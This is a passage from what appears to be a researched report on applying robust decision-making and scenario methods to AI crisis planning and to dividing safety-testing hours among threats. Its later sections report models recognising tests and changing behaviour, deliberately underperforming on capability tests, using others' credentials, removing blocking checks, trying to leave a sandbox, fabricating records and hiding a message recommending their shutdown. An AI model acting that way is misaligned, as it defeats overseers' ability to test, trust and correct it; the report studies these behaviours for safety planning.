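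*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out a common framework for calculating robustness measures and working out when they agree, and tests it on case studies from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. Measures can differ in what they score (the result, the regret, or whether the result is good enough), which futures they include, and how they combine the scores. For example, the worst-case rule uses one future for each plan, while the average uses them all.

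These differences matter only if the ranking of the plans changes from one future to another. If one plan does at least as well as its rivals in every future, as the leading plan for Lake Superior did, none of the rules in the table will rank a rival above it. The rules give different rankings when one plan is much better than another in some futures and much worse in others. That is likely when a team divides a fixed number of hours among threats, since every hour spent on one threat leaves less time for the rest.

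Analysts can reduce the problem by reporting several measures. *How robust is a robust policy?* used five to design policies for making Europe's energy system more sustainable, and found that each emphasised a different aspect of robustness. It recommends using more than one, and found it particularly valuable to separate a policy's average result from the variation in its results. With the three plans, moving from A to B lowers the average only from 6.75 to 6.5 but cuts the standard deviation from 6.6 to 3.8. Moving from B to C removes the remaining variation but lowers the average to 5. Many people would accept the first trade and refuse the second, but they couldn't see either in a single combined score.

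A planner limited to one measure should probably not use the worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, concludes that choosing the option with the best worst-case result is often too conservative. It describes minimising the largest regret as an alternative.

### No comparison group

Several studies compare robust plans with ordinary ones, but only inside a model. *Screening robust water infrastructure investments and their trade-offs under global change* (Huskova, Matrosov and colleagues, 2016) examines combinations of new supplies and conservation schemes that would meet London's estimated water demand in 2035. Combinations chosen using historical conditions often failed in future scenarios.

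This is a good reason not to assume that the future climate will be like the past. It is much weaker evidence for deep-uncertainty methods, because a planner using a probabilistic forecast that included climate change would also have avoided that mistake. A plan designed to cope with many scenarios also tends to look good in tests on similar ones.

Planners can keep most of the calculations used in ordinary risk analysis and add a stress test at the end, as *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) does for London's water supply. It measures risk as the expected annual cost of restrictions on water use, which requires probabilities, and counts a system as robust if that risk stays tolerable under a wide range of future conditions. The people affected can then decide how much to invest for each increase in robustness.

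No study seems to show a purely probabilistic analysis doing as well as one of these methods at a lower cost, and none seems to rule this out. Cost is a concern, though. RDM's developers acknowledge that many decision-makers cannot use the method because of the models it requires, and they have called for cheaper versions that rely more on expert judgement. The World Bank's full stress tests are affordable for a dam but not for a small project.

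Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the purpose of RDM as better decisions rather than better predictions. The chapter demonstrates the method on the carbon tax and subsidy problem that Robalino and Lempert modelled. The example is good for teaching, but no government's results are available to compare with it.

To measure whether decisions improve, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of similar decisions made with and without these methods. No published study appears to have done this for RDM, info-gap theory or decision scaling, and RDM's developers have said the method needs much more evaluation.

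A trial of these methods would have to be large, which helps explain why nobody has run one. Suppose 10% of ordinary plans fail and a better method would cut that to 5%. Researchers would need more than 400 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. There are not 800 comparable river basins, and many water plans take decades to succeed or fail.

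Researchers could instead give several teams the records available in, say, 1990, have each team use a different method to choose a plan, and compare how well the plans would have worked in the years since. This would be much cheaper than a trial, and the teams wouldn't have to wait for the results. But the teams would have to avoid using what they already know about those years, and each river has only one history, so a cautious plan might do badly only because the drought it was designed for never came.

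## Who has applied these methods to AI, and what did they find?

A few researchers have applied parts of these methods to AI, mostly to plan how governments should respond to a crisis. Nobody appears to have published a study that runs a model through many AI futures and then uses scenario discovery to find where a plan fails. The most developed attempt, a pilot from August 2026, uses the researchers' own ratings instead of a model.

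### Planning for a crisis without predicting it

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, asked what a government would need to be able to do in any AI crisis. Defence planners call this approach *capability-based planning*. "Capabilities" here refers to those of the government, not of AI systems.

They argue that needs are easier to work out than probabilities. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Experts may never agree on how likely this is, but officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether the law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the machines down.

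The pilot covers four classes of threat. For each class, the researchers chose three axes, each with two possible values.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have access to the AI | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or hasn't begun improving itself repeatedly |
| Power concentration | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The user has or lacks authority to use the AI this way | AI acts alone or a human approves |
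| AI and biology | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | The user has or lacks authority to use the AI this way | Few or many have access to the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | Few or many have access to the AI | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three two-valued axes give eight combinations. For cyberattacks, one combination would cover criminals releasing widely available AI agents that break into hospitals without further instructions. Another would cover an accident at the only company with access to a powerful model, after an employee approves the wrong action. The researchers looked for scenarios to fit the combinations, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. When several scenarios fitted, they chose the more severe. A full set for four classes would have 32 scenarios, but they report 28, and one of their charts shows 29.

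Choosing the axes first guards against lopsided lists of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios American emergency planners once used were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the planners drew from them. If researchers state their axes, a critic can at least see what they varied and what they left out.

However, the axes also determine the share of scenarios with each assumption, and in any scenario library those shares act as hidden weights. In a full set, half of the loss-of-control scenarios would assume that AI has already begun improving itself repeatedly, however unlikely a planner thinks that is.

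### Gates, scores and five rules

The researchers listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. To rate one of them in a given scenario, they first answered three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government do it in time without having prepared specifically?
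- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically take its place?

Raters then had to write down their reasons before giving it two scores from 1 to 3. One score is for effectiveness, from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. The other is for *externalities*, the harm that the government's own action would do.

Almost any intervention looks effective if the government makes it early enough, so raters split each scenario into steps and looked for the first one at which a well-meaning government would know it should act and could reach its target. They rated the intervention as if the government made it at that step. This stops raters from crediting a shutdown that nobody would have ordered because nobody yet knew anything was wrong.

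A government then picks a decision rule, and each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies that rule.

| Decision rule | When a scenario counts in a capability's favour |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is at least partly effective and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
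| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Suppose the only way to stop an escaped model is to cut off a cloud service that hospitals also depend on. Raters might call the cutoff necessary and highly effective but severely harmful. The scenario would then count in favour of containment under the load-bearing rule and, if the model threatened human existence, under the worst-case rule. It would not count in favour of containment under the other three rules.

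This procedure doesn't require a probability for any scenario. Someone who has probabilities can still use them to weight the scenarios when adding up the results.

### What the ratings showed

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They describe the results as illustrative and the ranking as tentative.

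Most rules put the 13 in nearly the same order. Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost every rule. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, while containment is decisive in a smaller number, so the decisive-only rule gave a different order. Containing a model's deployment came first under that rule, satisfying its condition in 32% of the 28 scenarios (about nine), while mobilising institutions satisfied it in only 4% (about one).

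If this agreement held up with more raters, a government could begin preparing before its members had settled how likely each threat is or how cautious to be. But the rules agree partly because their definitions overlap. Any scenario that counts under the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also counts under the no-regret rule, and any that counts under the worst-case rule also counts under the load-bearing rule. Overlapping rules can still disagree, as the decisive-only result shows, but agreement among five rules that share most of their conditions is much less reassuring than agreement among five independent ones.

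Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, while biological scenarios needed far fewer. When a response needs 12 capabilities, a gap in any one of them would make it fail. If a government had a 90% chance of carrying out each one successfully, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all 12 only about 28% of the time.

This makes it risky to choose what to fund by working down the ranking. A government that funded the top five capabilities would still fail in a scenario that needed 12. RDM avoids this problem by testing a whole plan at once, whereas the pilot rates each capability separately. The high count may partly result from the definition of "necessary", which includes a capability if other essential measures depend on it, so if containment is essential and depends on coordination, both are counted.

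The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much among scenarios in the same class as between classes. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that planners should focus more on the axes than on labels such as "cyber" or "bio". A government ready for one loss-of-control scenario could be badly unprepared for another. However, with about seven scenarios per class and so few raters, some of the variation within classes may be due to inconsistent rating.

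The pilot also found that global catastrophes short of extinction called for nine of the 13 capabilities. Existential scenarios added the other four, which were containment of computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. A government could estimate what those four would cost, but the list could change because the researchers had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios.

Twelve of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because health agencies and computer emergency teams already exist, while few officials have ever had to shut down a model against its developer's wishes, let alone one that resisted.

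One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capabilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Either the list of capabilities is missing something or an emergency response is the wrong way to handle that problem.

### The limits the researchers give

Expert time is the main constraint. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios involves 1,820 pairs. Each pair can require up to five judgements, so one complete set of ratings could take about 9,100 judgements, and a serious study would want several raters. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models as raters, but they say such ratings must first be checked against experts' ratings.

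They also acknowledge that many ratings are informed guesses, because no government has yet done what they rated. A different team would have chosen different classes and axes. Giving every scenario the same weight is also a choice, but unequal weights would require the predictions they wanted to avoid.

The researchers checked the mix in one way, by comparing their library with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those worlds, but most could not happen in the one called Slow Burn, so someone who expects AI to progress slowly would have good reason to reject the equal weights.

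The method identifies what governments need and gives an order of priority. It doesn't set a budget, account for what a particular government already has, or determine when to act. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revisiting the library at signposts agreed in advance, because the American planning scenarios kept shaping official lists long after the threats had changed.

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) uses 15 scenarios in five families. Within each family, the activity stays recognisable while the AI takes on more control, from assisting a student, to acting on the student's behalf, to replacing the student. In one family, an AI first helps a student privately in lectures, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. If a university's policy covers the first case but not the second, its staff know roughly where the policy stops working.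 The pilot's scenarios differ in several ways at once, which gives more variety but makes that point harder to find.

The university study also screened its scenarios for quality. Each scenario needed at least 12 of 16 points, and all that passed scored 15 or 16. One of the eight criteria concerned plausibility, so here too someone judged which futures to include.

### A registry of promises

AI developers, cloud companies and power grid operators would have to respond to a crisis alongside governments, and each might be counting on the others to do something they have no plan to do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), written before the pilot, proposes a Scenario Response Registry to deal with this.

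It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an if-then plan for those scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. The panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

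The developer of a model that copies itself to rented cloud computers might plan to ask the cloud company to shut the machines down, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order and the responsible agency assumes that the developer can handle it alone. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but reading all three together shows that nobody would stop the model quickly.

The organisations have to say what they would do about the escape, but they don't have to agree on how likely it is. This resembles RDM's approach of agreeing on decisions first. Mengesha cites RDM as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts, but the registry would test the plans with people and drills, not a computer model.

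Companies may decline to take part because they would have to pay for preparation that benefits everyone, and because a public commitment limits what they can do later. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their declared trigger occurred.

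The bond could backfire, because a company that would lose money by ignoring a trigger has a reason to choose a vague one, or one so high that it will probably never occur. The company may also hold most of the evidence about whether the trigger has occurred, so the authority would need its own way of checking. Mengesha recognises that coordination works best with institutions strong enough to verify commitments.

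Mengesha also supports the proposal with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people stopped contributing to a common fund when they didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay. The comparison is only partly convincing, because companies could use a registry to learn how others would respond but not where the danger begins, which is what people in the experiments didn't know.

Mengesha lists other ways the registry could fail. Organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, or treat filing as a substitute for preparing. Companies might also press the panel to leave out inconvenient scenarios. A minimal registry would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Trying it would be cheap and would show whether companies file anything useful.

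### Forecasts as raw material

RAND researchers have recently applied some of the reasoning behind RDM to advanced AI, though without its large simulations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. Because the review synthesizes other people's forecasts, its recommendations are not new evidence that the approach works.

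Forecasts of AI progress are a poor basis for a single plan. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The previous survey had put these dates at about 2060 and 2164. An agency that had built its plan around the previous survey's dates would soon have had to redo it.

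Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead. Planners would look for plausible scenarios that would matter a great deal and be hard to cope with. They would give priority to those that nobody has prepared for. Defence planners already do this for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

They also want planners to choose triggers for rethinking their assumptions. One is an AI system completing several-week software projects without help. Another is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners who had assumed a slow path to AGI should revise that assumption.

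These triggers are incomplete signposts. Two agencies could disagree about what "substantially" automated means, and a trigger to rethink is weaker than a trigger to take a specific action. If officials start designing a response only after the trigger is met, they lose much of the time it was supposed to give them.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasters estimate how the chance of an event would change under different policies, because officials learn little about what to do from hearing only that the chance is 20%. A set of such estimates, including the disagreements between forecasters, could supply the links between actions and outcomes that every RDM study needs in its model.

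### Six groups, one crisis

RAND also runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play senior American officials facing an emergency that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group works out what to recommend to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. In the first part, intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support, saying it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI.

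Participants' recommendations depended largely on their beliefs about reaching AGI first. Those who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if the government had to cut short its usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

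In assumption-based planning, the lasting advantage would be called a load-bearing assumption. The exercises were a good way to find it, because six groups can show what people argue about when they have to decide. But Predd and colleagues gave different people the same scenario, rather than testing one plan against many futures as exploratory modelling does. The exercises therefore can't show whether aggressive action would work, or under what conditions it would make things worse.

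In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also for RAND, Jackson (2026) compared how useful it would be to withstand AI accidents and misuse in four hypothetical worlds, from one where the benefits of AI far exceed the damage to one where the damage far exceeds the benefits. In the two middle worlds, a country that gets advanced AI later but suffers 5% lower costs eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

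Jackson presents this as an illustration. How quickly the runner-up catches up depends on how large the costs are, as some invented numbers show. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year and the leader's costs are 90, so the leader gains 10 a year. The runner-up starts five years later with costs 5% lower, so it gains 14.5 a year, and its total gain matches the leader's about 16 years after the leader started. If the leader's costs are 50 instead, the leader gains 50 a year and the runner-up 52.5, and catching up takes until 105 years after the leader started.

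A small advantage in resilience therefore matters quickly only when the costs of AI are close to its benefits. Jackson's four worlds are enough to make the argument, but a simulation that varied the costs, the head start and the size of the advantage could show where the argument holds. It could also let costs change over time. Jackson assumes for simplicity that they stay constant, which is doubtful if countries learn from their accidents.

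### Proposals to simulate

Several writers have called for more such work. Convergence Analysis' *scenario planning for ai x risk* proposes scenario planning as a complement to forecasts, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most neglected tools in AI governance. It recommends testing regulations in simplified models before adopting them, to look for unintended consequences and ways companies might adapt.

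Language models offer one way to do something similar with little effort. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite policy scenarios and evaluate them in large numbers. This solves the shortage of scenarios, but evaluations from one language model aren't independent and may all miss the same thing. An analyst also can't inspect the language model's assumptions one by one, as Robalino and Lempert could with the parameters of their energy model.

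The most direct proposal to use RDM is a forum post, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026). Drescher suggests building open-source software that generates tens of thousands of futures for organisations working on AI policy. The organisations would test their strategies in these futures, run PRIM on the failures, and choose signposts for the conditions it finds. Drescher also suggests a consultancy that would adapt the software to each client.

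One of the post's examples is a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make many of the world's advanced chips. China might blockade chip exports, blockade the supplies that the factories need, or invade. The factories might survive intact, keep running under military protection, close because staff stay at home, or be destroyed by their owner. That already makes 12 combinations, and differences in how the American or Dutch government has prepared would add more, so a committee would struggle to discuss them all.

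Drescher illustrates the method with the board game Othello. A player could test a strategy in billions of simulated games to find out when it fails, instead of predicting the opponent's moves. A computer can simulate these games because Othello's rules are known, but nobody knows the rules by which governments and AI companies would respond to one another. For that reason, Drescher seems too optimistic in expecting no major obstacles to applying a proven method in a new field.

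An earlier forum post proposed an agent-based model in which developers, regulators and the public each follow their own rules. Its author called the sketch very rough and left most of those rules unspecified. Specifying them would be the hardest part of the project and a good test of whether RDM can work here at all.

Drescher recognises three other risks. Governments and companies keep important developments secret, so a signpost may become visible only when it is too late to prepare. If many organisations used the same software, an error in it could make all their plans fail together. AI companies could also use the software to anticipate what their critics will do.

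In June 2026, Drescher knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance. This is one person's impression rather than a systematic search, but no later study seems to have done it either. The table sorts the work on AI by the parts of the method it uses.

| Part of the method | Who has used it | Who has only proposed or recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately varied scenarios | Mengesha and colleagues; *Stress-testing university AI governance*; Jackson, with four | Mengesha; Sarma and colleagues; Convergence Analysis |
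| Stress tests of decisions or policies | *Stress-testing university AI governance*; Predd and colleagues, with one scenario | Mengesha; Drescher |
| Large numbers of simulated cases | *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, with a language model | *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*; Drescher |
| Scenario discovery | Apparently nobody | Drescher |
| Revision at signposts | Apparently nobody | Mengesha and colleagues; Mengesha; Sarma and colleagues; Drescher |

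People have mostly used the parts of these methods that need no model of how actions lead to outcomes. A small team can write varied scenarios and rate responses to them in a few months. Scenario discovery needs hundreds or thousands of runs, each with a clear pass or fail, which nobody can produce by discussion.

Most of this work also concerns how governments and companies should respond to a dangerous AI system, rather than which dangers testers should look for. Tests serve mainly to trigger a planned response when a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold. This approach assumes that the developer was testing for the right thing.

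## Could these methods decide which AI threats are tested?

A testing team could apply robust decision making to its own testing plan, looking for futures in which a dangerous capability goes undetected. The team would start by filling in the same kind of table that the Sacramento transport study used.

| Part of the table | For an AI testing plan |
|---|---|
| Uncertain factors | Attackers' skill; the tools they have; how fully the tests draw out a capability; how well safeguards hold |
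| Levers | Hours for each threat; hours held in reserve; the signposts that release them |
| Relationships | How testing affects the chance of finding a capability, and how the capability leads to harm |
| Measure of failure | A severe threat goes undetected |

Any of the uncertain factors can make a test result misleading. For example, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. A safeguard that holds during a test may also fail once someone finds a way around it.

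A plan can also fail by raising false alarms. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests lead to needless restrictions, and that people may then distrust the tests when a real danger appears. A team could count false alarms separately, but the example below counts only missed threats.

### Eighty hours and four threats

In an invented example, a team has 80 hours and a list of four threats that would all do equal harm. In each future, one of the four is real, meaning that the model has the capability it requires. Every 20 hours of testing for that threat halves the chance of missing it:

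chance of a miss = 2^(−hours/20).

If the team spends all 80 hours on one threat, it misses that threat 6.25% of the time and always misses the other three. If it splits the hours evenly, it misses the real threat 50% of the time, whichever one it is. Let *p* be the probability that the team has concentrated on the real threat. Its overall chance of a miss is then

0.0625*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.9375*p*,

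which is below 50% only if *p* is above about 53%. That is the break-even probability for these two plans. Experts who put the likeliest threat at 30% and 50% should both choose the even split.

The team could also spend 10 hours on each threat and hold the other 40 until a signpost shows where to use them. The signpost might be a high score in one of the short tests, or a report of misuse by early users. If it points to the real threat, that threat gets 50 hours and the team misses it 17.7% of the time. If the reserve goes unused, the real threat gets only 10 hours and the team misses it 70.7% of the time. If *r* is the chance that the signpost works, this plan beats the even split when

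0.177*r* + 0.707(1 − *r*) < 0.5,

which requires an *r* above about 39%. A random guess among four threats would be right 25% of the time, so the signpost has to be better than a guess but doesn't have to be right even half the time.

The team can improve the plan by dividing the reserve evenly if no signpost has appeared by a deadline, which brings the chance of a miss in that case back to 50%. With this change, the plan is worse than an even split only when the signpost points to the wrong threat. It is better overall as long as the signpost is right more than 39% of the times it appears.

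### How hard is the capability to find?

Nobody knows whether 20 hours is the right halving time (the number of hours that halves the chance of a miss), so the table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Halving time | Even split misses | Reserve plan misses if the signpost works | Reserve plan misses if the reserve goes unused | Reliability the signpost needs | Probability needed to concentrate |
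|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6% | 0.1% | 25% | 75% | 94% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 3% | 50% | 53% | 75% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 18% | 71% | 39% | 53% |
| 40 hours | 71% | 42% | 84% | 32% | 39% |
| 80 hours | 84% | 65% | 92% | 28% | 32% |

When capabilities are easy to find, an even split finds most of them, so an unreliable signpost does more harm than good. When they are hard to find, the team will probably miss the threat under any of these plans, but a signpost only slightly better than a guess is worth using. If the team thinks its signpost works about half the time, it matters whether the halving time is 10 hours or 20, but not whether it is 20 or 80.

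Preparation time affects the choice more than the halving time does. Suppose the team needs 15 hours per threat to write tasks and find a specialist before testing can begin. An even split then leaves only five hours of testing per threat, and the team misses the real one 84% of the time. Concentrating on one threat leaves 65 hours of testing, and the team misses that threat about 11% of the time. The break-even probability falls from 53% to about 18%. The likeliest of four threats always has a probability of at least 25%, so concentrating on it is now better than an even split whatever the experts believe, which was not true for any halving time in the table.

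### No validated model connects test results to harm

The example gives an exact formula for the chance of a miss, but no real team has one. It also treats finding the capability as solving the problem. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, and that there is little guidance on using test results in a wider model of risk. They describe RDM and other decision techniques as "largely untested" for the most capable AI systems.

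Researchers have begun building such models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one approach breaks a representative attack into steps, uses test scores as stand-ins for some of the unknown quantities, and combines the estimates. It has been applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. But where past data are missing, researchers may have to rely on expert judgement, and nobody yet knows how well that works for AI.

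The best reply is that exploratory modelling was designed for models that nobody can validate. The team doesn't need an accurate miss rate if the same plan comes first under every reasonable formula. In the example no plan does, because the winner changes with preparation time. That is still useful, because a team can look up how long its last few tests took to prepare.

This reply is weaker when the threats differ in severity. The team then has to compare, say, a stolen database with an epidemic, and past timesheets won't help with that. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources, and a testing plan does both. The team can try several severity figures and report which ones change the plan, but if any do, someone has to make a value judgement.

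### Attackers can respond to the plan

Attackers may look for threats that a team hasn't tested, so it is misleading to treat their choice of threat as a fixed but unknown fact. A city planning for drought doesn't face this problem, because building a reservoir doesn't make a drought start somewhere else.

The team can instead assume an attacker who sees the test plan before choosing which threat to use. Suppose the model in the example has all four capabilities. If the team concentrates on one threat, the attacker uses another and always avoids the test. If the team splits its testing evenly, the attacker has at most a 50% chance of going undetected. Worst-case reasoning suits this part of the problem because the attacker is trying to bring about the worst case.

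The team might also hide which threats it tests. If it secretly picks one of the four threats at random and spends all its hours there, it misses the attack about 77% of the time, much worse than with an even split. But if each threat needs 15 hours of preparation, an even split misses the attack 84% of the time, while secretly picking two threats and giving each 40 hours misses it 71% of the time. Secrecy is more valuable when tests take longer to set up.

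Keeping the plan secret makes it harder for outsiders to check. Mengesha and colleagues defend publishing their crisis scenarios partly by arguing that an adversary could work out the gaps in a government's abilities anyway. That argument is weaker for a testing plan, since outsiders can't easily work out how a company divided its testing hours. A developer could show the detailed plan to an independent reviewer and publish only the general method.

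Not every attacker will study the plan, however. A criminal who wants money may use whatever tool is easiest to get. A team that prepares only for the cleverest attackers could spend too little on common attacks, so it should test its plan against both kinds of attacker.

### Models can recognise tests

A test result is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 746 transcripts in total. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

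This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked to. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models would raise the question themselves or act on the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and others, who found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities.

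Other results from late 2026 suggest that recognizing a test can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheated and added a line saying that the task measured how AI agents behave. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

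Models can also behave worse in a test than in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

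The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite response. The researchers acknowledge that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones, so some of the gap may have other causes.

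These studies are about how models behave, while a testing plan is mostly about what they can do. But a model could hide an ability. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a person told it to or by its own choice. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal this. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model doesn't always say so when it is aware of being tested.

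Suppose that, in the 80-hour example, there is a 30% chance that the model recognises every test and hides the capability. An even split then misses the real threat 65% of the time, and the reserve plan with a working signpost misses it 42% of the time. No amount of testing can bring the figure below 30%. The plans keep the same order because they all fail when the model hides the capability. The team can therefore still use the comparison to divide its testing hours, but it has more reason to spend some effort on other evidence.

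Anthropic's response is similar. Business Standard reports that the company is making tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real internal transcripts, while keeping other arguments that don't depend on those tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator went further and declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

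The ranking of the plans could change if models recognise some tests more easily than others. A team can check for this by running the same task with and without an obvious clue that it is a test, as peralice did, and comparing the results. It would have to repeat the check for each new model, because a test that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, according to an OpenAI warning reported by Infobae.

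### Threats that nobody listed

A search through combinations of known factors can't find a threat that involves an unknown factor. Lists of AI risks help, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that these lists may seem more complete than they are.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the real threat is not among the team's four. The even split then misses the real threat 60% of the time, because it gives no hours to unlisted threats. A reserve is more useful here, since the team can spend it on a threat it learns about later. If the signpost works as well for unlisted threats as for listed ones, it needs to be right only about 29% of the time to justify the reserve, instead of 39%.

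That assumption is generous, because people choose signposts for threats they already have in mind. Incident reports could reveal new threats, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may reflect what gets public attention rather than what is most common or severe.

A more open-ended search may help because it can find behaviour that nobody thought to write into a scenario. Infobae describes how OpenAI gives AI auditors a large amount of computing power to look for failures. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. But auditors can only find what a system does in the settings they explore, so they wouldn't find, for example, a new way for criminals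 to combine the model with other software.

### Experts are slower than model releases

The August 2026 pilot on crisis planning showed how slow expert ratings are, and AI systems may change before a larger panel can finish. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models in a few months. peralice published a finding that telling models about a test doesn't change their cheating, and Fable 5.2 overturned it four days later.

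Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They recommend watching several indicators continuously, including the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone and their scores on private tests.

A team can also ask experts for fewer updates. In the 80-hour example, the choice between the reserve plan and the even split depends on whether the signpost is right more than 39% of the time. If it has been right in 14 of the last 20 cases, a new expert panel is unlikely to change the decision, so the team can wait to convene one until the record gets closer to 39%. Other judgements, such as how well hospitals protect their networks, may change more slowly than the models do and need review less often.

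For ratings the team does need, Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving each expert only part of the list, with enough overlap to check whether they agree. They also suggest that experts explain their judgements in words, and that someone else or a language model convert these into scores. This should save time and make scores more consistent, but a language model could misread an expert's argument in the same way every time.

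### Searching within one threat

Search is much easier once the team has chosen a threat. To compare threats, the team needs a model of attackers, safeguards and harm, but to study one threat it can often run the AI system itself. Each run under a particular set of conditions serves as a future, and the team observes what the system does.

For example, a team testing for cyberattacks could vary the amount of help in the instructions, the software tools, the number of attempts and the safeguards. Three settings for each would give 81 combinations, and running each combination 50 times would take 4,050 runs. A computer may be able to finish these in a few days, and the team could then use scenario discovery to describe the conditions in which attacks succeed.

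The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to this. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied when AI models take actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They built 11 simulated workplaces and varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, including whether the model had a goal that conflicted with people's wishes and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the model's instructions about acting independently and the date in the scenario. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

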